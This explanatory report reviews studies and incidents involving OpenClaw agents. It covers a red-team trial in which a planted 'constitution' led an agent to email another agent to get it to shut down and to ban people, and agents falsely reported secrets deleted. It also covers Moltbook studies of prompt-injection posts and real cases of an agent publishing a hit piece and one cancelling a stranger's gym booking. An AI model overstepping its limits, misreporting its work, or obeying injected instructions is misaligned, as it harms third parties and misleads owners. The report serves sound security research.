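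On 19 February, after the two weeks had ended, Shapira used the same trick to spread a false accusation. Shapira posed as Wendler and told Ash that a named but fictitious person was threatening Wendler and others. Ash warned all its email contacts as instructed, and within minutes several people wrote to ask about the message. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but couldn't because its account happened to be temporarily suspended for an unrelated reason.

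### What agents passed to each other

Agents could teach each other useful things. Doug had learned, with human help, to download research papers, and the researchers asked it to teach Mira. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked automated visitors. Mira reported the problems, and one of the alternatives Doug suggested worked. The lesson included ways around the website's block, so even this friendly exchange spread a practice the website's operators might not have welcomed.

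In a more worrying case, a researcher who was not Ash's owner persuaded the agent to co-write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the document was on an outside website, where the researcher could change it at any time, just as Moltbook's operator can change that site's instruction file.

The researcher then added "holidays" to the constitution, each with its own rules of behaviour. On one holiday, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused to follow the rules about half the time. After each refusal, the researcher reworded the text, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied every time. It sent Flux manipulative emails meant to make Flux shut down. It also removed people from the Discord server, including Shapira, because the constitution listed them as banned.

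Ash also shared the link with Jarvis, although the constitution contained no instruction to do so and nobody on Discord had asked it to. This shows that an agent can pass a compromised document to another agent unprompted. The case doesn't show Jarvis following the document's instructions, so it is weaker evidence of a chain reaction than Vaid's later experiments on cheating.

### Attacks that failed

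Some of the more technical attacks failed. One researcher tried to get an agent to publish a fake system update containing encoded instructions. Any agent that followed them would have sent identifying information to an outside address and spread a false warning about lost data. The agent decoded the instructions, recognised an attempt to steal data and refused to publish the update. The researcher next hid similar instructions in an image, then claimed to have switched off the safety settings, and then added labels that imitated an administrator's commands. The agent refused every time, even when the researcher tried more than 14 variations of the last approach.

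Ash refused to forge an email's sender, even after Shapira called it a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had just given private emails to a non-owner, refused to change the bank account number in one of them. The non-owner pointed out that it had the technical access, but Jarvis would use only the normal email interface.

Two successes were less solid than they looked. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira claiming to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly suspected a trick, but they checked by messaging the Discord account to ask whether it was genuine, and they accepted the reply as proof. If the account had been stolen, the thief could have given the same answer. The agents also rejected every other way of proving identity the researcher offered, so a real owner who had lost the account might have been unable to convince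 them.

In the other case, Shapira asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the two agents later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that Shapira was probing both of them. Mira agreed and said it would stop carrying out such requests. The warning was useful and no person had asked for it, but the researchers found no lasting entry about it in Mira's memory files, so Mira may have had no record of it in its next session.

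Obvious attacks tended to fail, but requests that sounded like they came from a colleague in a hurry often succeeded. Shapira and colleagues conclude that low-effort social manipulation may be a more immediate practical threat than technical jailbreaks. The cases are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it, because the researchers did not try both kinds of attack equally often and did not record every failed attempt.

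### Reports that did not match the facts

Agents often reported finishing things they had not finished. After the email reset, Ash said that the secret was gone. Wendler found out that it was still there only by looking at the mailbox.

In a similar case, Ash published a document naming six lab members without their consent, and one of them complained. Ash offered to remove the name, but the researcher rejected this and each later offer as inadequate. Under this pressure, Ash deleted names and other details from its memory files and agreed to leave the server. It said that the record was gone, although the names were still in the current conversation. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who wrote, because it could not mute the channel. The dispute ended when Wendler told Ash that it could stay. Ash accepted at once, so it still deferred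 to its owner, but Wendler stepped in only after Ash had spent over an hour promising to leave.

A report can also be accurate but leave out what the owner needs to know. When a non-owner asked Ash to watch a file, Ash started two background programs that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop, but it left the two programs running and offered to build a larger version.

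This can happen without any intention to deceive. Ash may have equated wiping its local email with deleting the message because it did not check the provider's copy. Either way, an owner who reads only the agent's messages will believe that the problem is solved. NolanSmyth and colleagues later found a similar gap in coding agents. For anything important, the owner needs to check the mailbox, the files or the list of running programs, or use software that checks them independently of the model.

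### Little action without a prompt

The agents seldom used their ability to act on their own. OpenClaw gave them heartbeats and scheduled jobs, so an agent could have listed the steps towards a goal and worked through them each time it woke up. But they usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when their owner had told them to act autonomously, as Ash's had. They rarely created scheduled jobs unless their owner told them to.

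Faulty software was part of the reason. Before an OpenClaw upgrade on 10 February, scheduled jobs often failed to run, and a person was usually involved in actions that appeared autonomous, for example by restarting a failed job or telling the agent to check its email.

Even routine work needed close attention. The agent was told to check email and respond when appropriate, but it answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had told it when to stop. Over several days, the researchers first had the agent devise a way to track its replies, and later restricted it to unread mail.

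An attempt to create an endless conversation also failed. A non-owner told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a comment and a further question. They did so for about an hour, while also designing a system for coordinating agents, and then stopped the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going.

The trial therefore provides little evidence about what an agent does when no one has prompted it. Most of the harm began with a message from a person, and the agent acted without its owner reviewing the result. The agents' passivity isn't very reassuring, because they had few working opportunities to act alone before the upgrade, and a newer model or a better scheduler could change how often they do.

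### How much weight the trial can bear

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that vulnerabilities exist, and a single counterexample is enough to show that. If Jarvis gives a stranger an owner's Social Security number once, the claim that it protects such data is false. The study's website links most cases to chat or session logs, so readers can check many of the conversations.

The trial cannot be used to estimate how often such failures happen, because nobody counted all the attempts and the researchers changed their approach whenever an agent resisted. Ash refused about half the instructions in the constitution, but that is not a stable rate, since one determined person chose the wording. Several of the people who attacked the agents also wrote the paper, and people looking for failures will naturally describe the ones they find.

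The trial also does not provide a fair comparison between the models. Kimi agents appear in the most destructive cases, which is consistent with the wide gap between the two models in Shan and colleagues' test. But the researchers did not try the same attacks on every agent, and the two Claude agents also obeyed non-owners. Both models and the version of OpenClaw used in the trial are now several releases old.

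OpenClaw's maintainers objected to the study, according to *The Premise*, an unsigned web page that takes their side. It reports that Steinberger and a maintainer named Vignesh said the researchers had turned a personal assistant into a public group bot, had not compared it with similar systems, and had created the weakness themselves by connecting it to Moltbook. Vignesh called it "pretty disingenuous" to set up software in ways its makers had not intended and then claim to have tested its security.

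The complaint about the set-up is largely fair. An owner who follows OpenClaw's advice would not let twenty strangers directly message an agent with an unrestricted shell. The researchers acknowledge this and say they did not mean to criticise an unfinished product. But people do put personal agents into group chats, and the trial shows what they risk. The missing comparison would matter more if the researchers had claimed that OpenClaw was worse than its competitors. The criticism about Moltbook explains few of the results, since most of the attacks came through Discord and email.

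### Which failures better engineering could fix

Shapira and colleagues distinguish contingent failures, which better engineering can probably fix, from fundamental ones, which may require a different design. The broken scheduler was a contingent failure, and the upgrade fixed it. The lack of a tool for deleting a single email was also an engineering gap, but Ash's decision to reset the whole account was a separate failure of judgement.

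The researchers attribute the deeper problems partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a reliable representation of whom the agent serves, whom else its actions affect and what it owes each of them. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or forceful. They could install software and change their own settings, but often failed to recognise when they had reached their limits and should stop and ask the owner. They also kept poor track of who could see what. Ash, for example, discussed a secret in a public channel. Hiding the model's reasoning from users would not prevent such leaks if the agent then wrote the same information in a shared file.

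The researchers consider prompt injection a fundamental problem, for much the same reason as David C. They also classify the impersonation case as fundamental, and argue that the problem would remain even with an added layer of authentication. That seems too pessimistic about impersonation. If software outside the model checked the permanent user number, a false display name would no longer be enough to gain the owner's privileges. A non-owner with legitimate access could still persuade the agent to do something harmful, but not by pretending to be the owner.

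The constitution is a better example of a lasting problem, because Ash had correctly identified the person and still took rules from that person's document. In October, Li and colleagues got harmful text into OpenClaw's MEMORY.md in 53% to 73% of cases, depending on which of four other models they used. An owner can make the file read-only, but then the agent can't save new facts to it, such as a child's change of school.

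## What agents were exposed to on Moltbook

The researchers who manipulated Ash and Jarvis had to contact them first. On Moltbook, agents fetch strangers' posts on their own, so an attacker can reach an agent without knowing it exists. Because the posts are public, outsiders can download them and count the hostile ones, which they can't do with messages in private inboxes.

Three groups did this with material from the forum's first weeks and got 18.28%, 18.4% and 27.6%. The first two figures are close only by coincidence, because one is the share of posts that are harmful and the other is the share that contain certain words. None of the three measures the share of posts that attack the agents reading them.

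### Harmful posts and malicious posts

In *When Agents Talk*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) analysed 228,684 posts published by about 39,500 accounts from 28 January to 13 February. A language model classified the posts as benign or harmful, then sorted the 41,793 harmful ones (18.28%) by type. Posts that fitted several types were counted under the most serious one.

About 70% of the harmful posts were "manipulative", a category that includes flattery, appeals to fear, demands for obedience and anti-human rhetoric. A post announcing the end of the human age could count even if it didn't ask readers to do anything. When specialists checked about 400 of the model's classifications by hand, they disagreed most often with those in this category, and 10a Labs warns that the category may include too many posts. Toxic posts made up 3.7% of all posts. These contain insults and harassment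 but don't give agents anything to carry out.

That leaves 3,378 malicious posts, or 1.48% of the total. A cybersecurity specialist reviewed the posts in this category, so this figure deserves more trust than the 18.28%. One post offered agents free access to a well-known model through a stranger's server, which could have let the stranger read every prompt and alter the answers. Others urged agents to install skills from unknown addresses, or casually asked them what secret keys they held.

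The malicious category includes more than attacks on agents. One of its largest groups of similar posts, 5.36% of the malicious total, consisted of predictions that civilisation would collapse, all from two accounts. These posts seem unlikely to harm an agent's owner.

Harmful posts also appeared in ordinary discussions of trading, automation and agent tools, so an owner could not have kept an agent away from them just by telling it to stick to practical subjects.

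### Posts that contain instructions

In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute searched 39,026 posts for instructions of any kind, harmful or not. They labelled a post "action-inducing" if it contained even one word or phrase such as "run", "must" or "how to", and 7,173 posts (18.4%) did.

Text can match the word list without being an attack. "You should get some rest" would match, as would a warning that agents must never share their keys, but a scam written as a happy customer's story might not. The figure shows that agents often encountered text that told readers to do something, as one would expect on a forum where agents exchange technical advice.

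Manik and Wang used keywords to sort 5,712 comments from other accounts into endorsements, warnings, insults and everything else. Most fell into the last group. Endorsements outnumbered warnings overall, and insults were rare. But posts with instructions drew a larger share of warnings than other posts, and slightly fewer endorsements. Manik and Wang interpret this as a simple form of norm enforcement that arose without moderators.

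That may be right, but keywords are a crude way to detect warnings. A comment that calls a plan "risky" may go on to praise it. The sample also has only about one comment for every seven posts, so most posts with instructions probably had no warning. Warnings could still help where they appear. In Vaid's experiments with networks of agents, cheating spread much less when honest agents posted warnings.

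### Labels by resemblance

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues at the University of Passau in Germany report the highest of the three figures in *Form Without Function* (2026). They labelled 394,221 posts and about 2.1 million comments collected from 27 January to 9 March, and classified 27.6% of them as toxic (3.1%), manipulative (17.3%) or malicious (7.2%).

Software labelled most of these items, and no person or language model judged them individually. The researchers started with 44,376 posts that two experts had already labelled. The software turned each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers, and found 20 typical points for each label. It then gave every other post and comment the label of the nearest point.

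This makes it practical to label millions of items, but an item can resemble malicious content without being malicious. A post that warns agents about a cryptocurrency scam uses much of the same vocabulary as the scam and may get the same label. The method classed 48% of the items about economics as malicious. Some of these surely are, since scammers write about money, but mislabeling of this kind would produce the same pattern.

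The labelled posts may also have been too old to represent later content. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists a set of about 44,000 posts with toxicity labels, apparently the one the Passau group used, that covers only 27 to 31 January. If so, the group used examples from the forum's first five days to judge the following five weeks. At least one of the group's figures must be wrong, because its percentages for economics, promotion and technology imply about 236,000 malicious items in those three topics alone, but its total for all topics is 179,136.

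| Study | What it counted | How it detected it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | Language model, with a sample checked by hand | 18.28% |
| 10a Labs | Malicious posts only | Language model, then a specialist's review | 1.48% |
| Manik and Wang | Posts with instruction words | Word list | 18.4% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts and comments | Resemblance to labelled posts | 27.6% |
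| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Malicious posts and comments only | Resemblance to labelled posts | 7.2% |

10a Labs and the Passau group define "malicious" in almost the same words, as explicit malicious intent or illegal acts such as scams, privacy leaks and instructions for abuse. The fivefold gap between 10a Labs' 1.48% and the Passau group's 7.2% must therefore come mostly from differences in method, the later weeks in the Passau data, and its comments, which made up 84% of its items. 1.48% is the better starting point for estimating how often an agent meets an attack in a post.

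The share of posts counted as safety-related depends on how broadly a study defines the term. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) classed 28.7% of an early set of 137,485 posts as "safety-related". This looks similar to the Passau result, but it could include posts in which an agent reflected on its inner life, because one of the paper's safety-related categories was "consciousness & agency".

Some of the most alarming-looking material also showed incompetence. In at least fifteen of the 587 posts about hacking that the Passau group examined, the same scanning tool failed because whoever ran it had left out a required setting, and nobody corrected the mistake between posts.

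### Floods from a few accounts

Ten accounts produced 20.5% of the harmful items in the Passau data (141,258 of 688,418). The most prolific one repeated nearly the same text thousands of times, and two others posted almost nothing that the method classified as harmless. Other users gave the ten accounts 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes.

10a Labs traced two posting campaigns on 31 January to two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, which one person probably controlled. The campaigns produced 7,179 posts in total. One promised upvotes in return for upvotes under the slogan "No more humans", and it reached 4,999 posts in one minute. At the forum's usual pace that day, that many posts would have taken roughly three hours. An agent that fetched the newest posts just afterwards might have seen only posts from this campaign.

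The campaigns also affected the statistics. If the classifier marked all 7,179 posts as harmful, they made up 17% of the harmful posts 10a Labs found in seventeen days, and excluding them would lower the share of harmful posts from 18.28% to 15.6%.

The other campaign is more relevant to security. Its 1,884 posts contained a prompt injection that imitated a system message and was designed to make agents upvote posts and follow accounts. The largest group of similar posts in 10a Labs' malicious category has only about 207 posts, so most of these near-identical injections probably received a milder label, such as "manipulative". If so, the 1.48% includes some posts that were no threat to agents and leaves out many that were meant to control them. Adding all 1,884 would raise the figure to 2.3%.

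A flood like this needs only one person with a script. An attacker could instead write a post that persuades each agent that reads it to pass it on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) got such messages to spread between agents in simulations, though harmful ones spread less well and a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all of them. They suspect that flooding is easier on Moltbook, because any post can reach any agent without help from other agents. Self-spreading text would matter more in a company where an outsider can reach only one agent and needs it to influence the rest.

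### Who was writing

People could post on Moltbook from the beginning, although it was meant only for posts by agents and Manik and Wang describe their data as free of human-written content. Reece Rogers, a journalist at *Wired*, posted by sending the site the same commands that its skill gives to agents. The news site 404 Media found that an exposed database let anyone post as any agent. These findings show that people could pose as agents, but not how many did.

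Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate from the timing of posts whether agents were posting on a schedule or being prompted by people. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person will tend to prompt it in bursts. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, for instance, give about 0.2. Gaps of 6 minutes, 12 minutes, 3.7 hours and 12 hours also average 4 hours, but give a value above 1.

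Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure and 54.8% were human-influenced, with the rest in between. The other 82% of accounts had posted too little to classify.

Irregular posting has other explanations, though. An agent may wake on time and find nothing worth posting, or its owner may close the laptop it runs on. Moltbook was also offline for 44 hours midway through the period. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours, with ten gaps before the shutdown and ten after it. It would score about 1.4 and look human-influenced if the calculation counted the shutdown as another gap. Two days after the site returned, its instruction file shortened the interval between checks from at least four hours to 30 minutes, which could also make a punctual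 agent look erratic.

Li's results for shorter periods support this doubt. In three-day windows, the autonomous share was 9.2% just before the shutdown, 47.9% just after it and 39.3% from 7 to 10 February. The 15.3% for the full two weeks is therefore probably too low, although the method can also overcount by treating a spammer's regular script as an autonomous agent.

Li's main check on the method relies on the same shutdown. Moltbook had reset every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This shows that accounts with irregular timing had more attentive owners, but not that those owners wrote the posts. Li also attributes the later rise in accounts with regular timing to scheduled agents not needing reconnection, but the reset meant that every agent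 had to be reconnected.

Li traced each of six themes that had made headlines, including claims of consciousness and a joke religion called Crustafarianism, to the first account that posted about it. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous, although Li could not classify two of them from timing alone. One theme, writing about "my human", matched a suggestion in Moltbook's own skill. Li also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that some viral screenshots came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

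Li also found four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all on 5 February. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. One person with a script may have run all four. Li reports that they produced 32% of all comments, but that is their share of the dataset, which contained only 11.6% of the site's comments. They wrote at least 3.4% of the full 3.86 million.

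People almost certainly directed a good part of what appeared on Moltbook, but the share is unknown. 10a Labs says its findings do not depend on that share, because a harmful post is dangerous to an agent that reads it, whoever wrote it. For example, if a post got the parent's agent to reveal the password to the school inbox, the harm to the parent would be the same whether a person or an agent had written it.

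This is a good reply about the risk to the reader, but the dispute still matters. Posts that people wrote or ordered are not evidence of what agents do unsupervised. The dispute also affects the number of potential victims, because an account used only by a script to post has no agent behind it that could read an injection and fall for it. Moltbook's count of registered agents, which security researchers at Wiz traced to only about 17,000 owners in early February, is therefore a poor measure of how many agents were exposed.

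### From exposure to risk: an illustration

A rough calculation shows how a small share of malicious posts could add up for one owner. It is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose an agent checks Moltbook every 30 minutes and reads ten posts each time:

- 48 checks a day × 10 posts = 480 posts a day
- 1.48% of 480 = about 7 malicious posts a day
- 7.1 a day × 30 days = about 213 malicious posts a month

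If the agent obeys one malicious post in 1,000, the chance that it resists all 213 in a month is 0.999^213, or about 81%. The chance that it obeys at least one is about 19%. If it obeys one in 10,000, that chance falls to about 2%.

The compliance rates are invented. In controlled tests, the share of attacks that succeeded has ranged from none to well over half, depending on the model, the safeguards and the attacks, and none of those tests used a representative sample of Moltbook posts. Because the result depends so heavily on the compliance rate, an owner can't use the calculation to estimate the real risk.

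The calculation also treats every malicious post as a separate attempt with the same chance of success. Many of the posts were copies or close variants, and an agent that ignored one would probably ignore the others. 10a Labs sorted the malicious posts into 74 classes. If each class gave an attacker only one attempt, with a one in 1,000 chance of success, the monthly risk would be about 7% instead of 19%. This similarity is less reassuring across many owners, because agents that share a model tend to fall for the same attacks.

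The calculation also assumes that the ten posts are a fair sample of the forum. Upvotes could push malicious posts out of sight, or a flood of them could fill the feed. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post for the first time, the post was usually new and had fewer than ten upvotes (86% of cases). Agents seem to read a lot that no one has vetted, so the assumption is more reasonable for them than for people browsing a list of popular posts. The calculation leaves out comments, although an agent that opens a discussion reads those too. In the Passau data, only about a fifth of malicious comments appeared under posts also labeled malicious, so an agent that opened only harmless posts could still have encountered malicious comments.

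How often the agent checks the forum matters as much as any of this, and its owner can easily reduce that, unlike what strangers post. Under the forum's original four-hour schedule, the same agent would read 60 posts a day and meet about 27 malicious ones a month. If one in 1,000 malicious posts succeeded, its monthly risk would be under 3%.

Successful attacks also differ in how much harm they do. The injection campaign of 31 January was meant to gain upvotes and followers. An agent that obeyed it would have helped a spammer and probably done its owner no harm, whereas an agent that installed a stranger's skill could have given away everything on the machine.

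### After Meta's purchase

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March, one day after the Passau group stopped collecting data. The best later data are in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), which was first published in February and revised in October. The revised version covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

The Passau group had collected 1.3 million posts by 9 March. If the two datasets are similarly complete, about two-thirds of the posts in the October version were written after the purchase. But De Marzo, Marin and Garcia studied how popularity and attention spread through the forum and did not classify posts as harmful or harmless. The 1.48% figure might have fallen if spammers lost interest, or risen if ordinary owners left first. Running 10a Labs' classifier on the newer posts would be a fairly simple way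 to find out.

### What the agents did next

A malicious post can be widely read and still have no effect, and none of the three content studies traced an agent to its owner's machine to check for effects there. 10a Labs says it did not try to measure whether any agent was compromised, and Manik and Wang had no data on whether anyone carried out the instructions they counted.

Zerhoudi and colleagues come closest to measuring behaviour, because they compared activity before and after changes to Moltbook's instruction files. Around 1 March, a new version added an instruction not to post just because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. The researchers had only four days of data after the change, and volume had surged in the week before it, so some of the drop may have happened anyway. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect until it became an explicit step in the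 routine. This suggests many agents followed the site's instruction file. But their owners had agreed to that file, and an agent may treat a stranger's post quite differently.

The Passau group also searched the posts and comments for leaked secrets. It found 7,944 email addresses and 114 strings that looked like passwords, access keys or login tokens, counting repeats. It couldn't confirm that any of the keys worked, partly because some were already several days old when it checked them. These findings are mildly reassuring about agents leaking credentials in public, but they provide little evidence about theft, because a thief would have the agent send a stolen key to a private server, where researchers studying the forum wouldn't see it.

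To learn how often that happened, researchers would need records of what agents did on their owners' computers after each visit to Moltbook. Owners have good reason not to share them, because they would contain the private files and messages an attacker would want.

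## Reported cases of agents acting in public without supervision

Outsiders can learn about some agents' actions without access to the owners' computers, because those actions visibly affect other people. A few such cases made the news in 2026. The agents were working for real owners, not in experiments, but many of the details come from people with a stake in the story.

### An attack on a matplotlib maintainer

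The owner of an agent called MJ Rathbun wanted to find out whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. In an anonymous statement reproduced in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the owner describes telling the agent to find bugs in such projects, fix them and submit the fixes. The agent also had to schedule its own checks of GitHub, answer comments there, and blog often about its work, so the owner could read the blog instead of receiving messages.

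On 10 February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, the agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million monthly downloads. The change was meant to make one small operation 36% faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project had reserved that task for human contributors. Within about 30 to 40 minutes, the agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. It also linked to the post in the public discussion of the code and accused Shambaugh of prejudice, in a reply quoted in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026). The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online.

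The incident harmed Shambaugh, though it is hard to say how badly. Roughly a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute took the agent's side, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh also worried that a future employer might ask a chatbot to review a job application and that the chatbot might find the post and repeat its accusations, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes spending hours that same day on a public reply, which seemed to have worked "for now". The news site Ars Technica then made things worse by publishing quotes attributed to Shambaugh that its reporter's AI tool had invented, and it apologised.

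The agent itself announced the attack to its target, so nobody had to discover it. The code request, the blog posts and their times are all public, but the owner's word is almost the only evidence of what passed between the owner and the agent. The owner's statement appeared on the agent's own blog, so whoever wrote it probably controlled the agent, but the statement could still be false. The owner has since deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), so any private logs on them are presumably gone too.

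### What 59 hours of activity can show

Shambaugh used GitHub's public data to reconstruct when the agent was active. The agent worked from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, at regular intervals day and night, and published the attack 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

The log is good evidence that software was doing the work, because a person would have had to stop to sleep. It is much weaker evidence of whether the owner ordered the attack. An owner can type "write something about this maintainer" in a few seconds, and the public activity would look the same. The speed of the agent's research and writing is also weak evidence on this point, since an agent writes just as fast when someone has told it what to write.

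The AI Incident Database also reports the probabilities Shambaugh assigned to three explanations: 75% that the agent wrote the post without its owner instructing, reviewing or approving it, 20% that the owner directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote the post or prompted it by hand in a chat session. These probabilities are one person's judgement, and much of the evidence listed for the first explanation, such as the machine-like prose, is evidence only against the third.

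The owner probably did not direct the attack. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a prank, and the attack stayed up after the apology, which suggests that nobody was managing the blog closely. However, the owner stayed silent for six days, remained anonymous, and had an obvious reason to play down any involvement. A 20% chance that the owner directed the attack may be a little low, because the strongest evidence against it is the owner's own denial.

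Others had doubts from the beginning. Willison thought the post looked like something an OpenClaw agent might write unprompted, but pointed out that an owner could easily get an agent to write such a post while staying in full control. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* found some of the more alarmed commentators too credulous.

### How far the owner's instructions explain the post

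The owner also published the agent's persona file, SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, champion free speech, push back against humans or AIs who tried to intimidate it, and not stand down if it was right. The file's "only real rule" was not to be obnoxious (in coarser language) or leak private information, and it allowed everything else.

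Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to jailbreak a model, and no instructions to harm anyone.

But it explains a good deal when combined with the owner's other instructions. The owner had told the agent to blog about its dealings on GitHub and to respond to comments by itself. When the agent reported a comment, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". An agent that follows all of these instructions will eventually get into a dispute on GitHub and publish a blog post refusing to back down, without anyone reading the post first.

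The instructions don't explain why the agent attacked Shambaugh personally instead of defending its code. The attack also arguably broke the file's only real rule. The agent submitted code to many projects but is known to have attacked only one maintainer, so the file didn't make it respond this way routinely. Researchers could test the file's influence by repeatedly giving agents the same rejection, half the time with this file and half with OpenClaw's default one, and counting the attacks. They would need to try several models, because the owner kept switching between models from different providers.

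It is also unclear who wrote the file. Shambaugh thinks misspellings such as "Your a" and "ammendment" point to a person, while many other lines read like a model's work. OpenClaw's default version invites the agent to revise its own persona. The owner claimed not to know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added, and said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. The file instructed the agent to tell its user about any change. If the agent wrote those lines, either it failed to report them or the owner paid no attention.

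Whether the owner wrote an agent's combative persona or let the agent write it matters for understanding how agents drift, but less for judging the owner's supervision. In both cases, the owner let the agent publish under that persona without review.

The owner protected their own personal data by running the agent in a sandboxed virtual machine and giving it separate accounts. The agent read strangers' comments and could publish, but it had no private data to leak, so it would probably have satisfied Meta's Rule of Two. To protect Shambaugh as well, the owner would have needed to require approval for public posts, or at least for posts about named people.

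The six days after the attack are harder to excuse than the attack itself because, even if nobody supervised the original post, the owner knew at least that it had drawn complaints and let the agent carry on. By the owner's account, the agent passed on some of the negative feedback, and the owner replied only "you should act more professional". The agent went on submitting code to other projects and blogging about it. The owner has never explained why they let it continue. Shambaugh guesses that they were too curious about the outcome to stop the experiment.

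### The gym booking

In the second case, the owner was in the conversation when the agent acted. Andrew Bird, who lives in Melbourne and works in the AI industry, was tired of competing for places in popular gym classes, so he asked an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to book them. He had previously used it for emails, a calendar and restaurant bookings, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, which reproduces a BBC report.

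Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* reports that the agent found it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, then asked whether the agent could move Bird up. The agent noticed that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the top of the list, which moved Bird up to third. When Bird asked it to undo the change, it replied that it could not add the person back.

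Bird had asked to move up the waiting list, but hadn't asked the agent to remove anyone. Someone can only move up if people ahead of them leave or someone changes the order. A human assistant would probably have answered that it wasn't possible without cheating. The agent instead responded to the question by experimenting with a real person's reservation.

The person harmed was the gym member who lost first place and may never have learned why. The harm was small, and Bird called it "not the end of the world".

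The case became known because the agent told Bird what it had done. Bird had the agent write a report on the flaw for the gym and also described the incident in a blog post. The incident drew little public attention until ABC News, the Australian broadcaster, covered it on 10 August 2026, so many accounts date it to August. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates it to 30 April.

This case is less well documented than the coverage suggests. Bird's original post, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, reports that the agent could cancel other members' reservations, but it doesn't mention an actual cancellation or name OpenClaw. Both details come from the later ABC report, for which Bird supplied chat logs and screenshots. Bird has since deleted the post and declined to talk to the BBC. Anthropic and the developer of the booking software did not respond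 to requests for comment, according to Engadget.

Chat logs are better evidence than memory, but they mainly record what the agent reported. In the two-week trial at Northeastern, an agent called Ash said it had deleted a secret that was still in the mailbox. Bird could presumably check the move from fourth to third on the gym's website, but the gym's own records would be stronger evidence.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security and intelligence agency, issued a statement the next day advising people to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to review what they do. The statement attributes the facts of the case to ABC News, so it doesn't independently confirm them. ASD (2026) interprets the case as an example of "specification gaming", where a system technically achieves its objective in a way its user didn't intend. The term fits well, because Bird wanted a better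 position on the waiting list and the agent got one by removing somebody else.

Bird also had mixed incentives. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* notes that Bird works for a company that sells AI products. A story about a startlingly capable agent is good publicity for such a company, and Bird concludes in the post that agents are still worth the permissions they need. But the story is also rather embarrassing for Bird, who caused a stranger to lose a place in a Pilates class, and people seldom invent stories like that about themselves.

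### What the re-creation adds

Aikido Security, a company that sells security software, built an imitation booking site with the same two flaws to see whether the same thing would happen again. The web page enforced a seven-day booking limit but the server did not, so any program that contacted the server directly could ignore the limit. The server also let any logged-in user cancel any reservation.

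They then held ten conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 in an OpenClaw release from 1 April. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) gives the total as 1,130 messages and tool calls. No prompt included a request to exploit a flaw, but the agent got past the seven-day limit in nine of the ten runs, five times after the first message. In two runs, it also cancelled another member's confirmed booking before stopping on its own.

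In the first run, cancelling a booking automatically gave the place to the next person on the waiting list. The agent then acknowledged that it shouldn't have tested a real reservation and that one member had lost a place. The member was imaginary, but the agent showed no sign in its reply of knowing this. Its judgement was sound, but it came after the cancellation had gone through.

Aikido's test makes Bird's story more plausible. The same model did something very similar in the same framework, and Aikido had complete transcripts and controlled the site's records. Before the test, it was reasonable to doubt that an agent would do such a thing without a hint from its owner. The test can't confirm that the events in Melbourne took place, because Aikido copied the flaws from reports of them.

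Under these conditions, the agent usually ignored a limit that only the web page enforced, but it cancelled someone else's booking much less often. The headlines did not distinguish between these two acts. Both rates are imprecise because there were only ten runs. The 95% confidence interval is about 56% to nearly 100% for ignoring the limit and about 3% to 56% for cancelling a booking.

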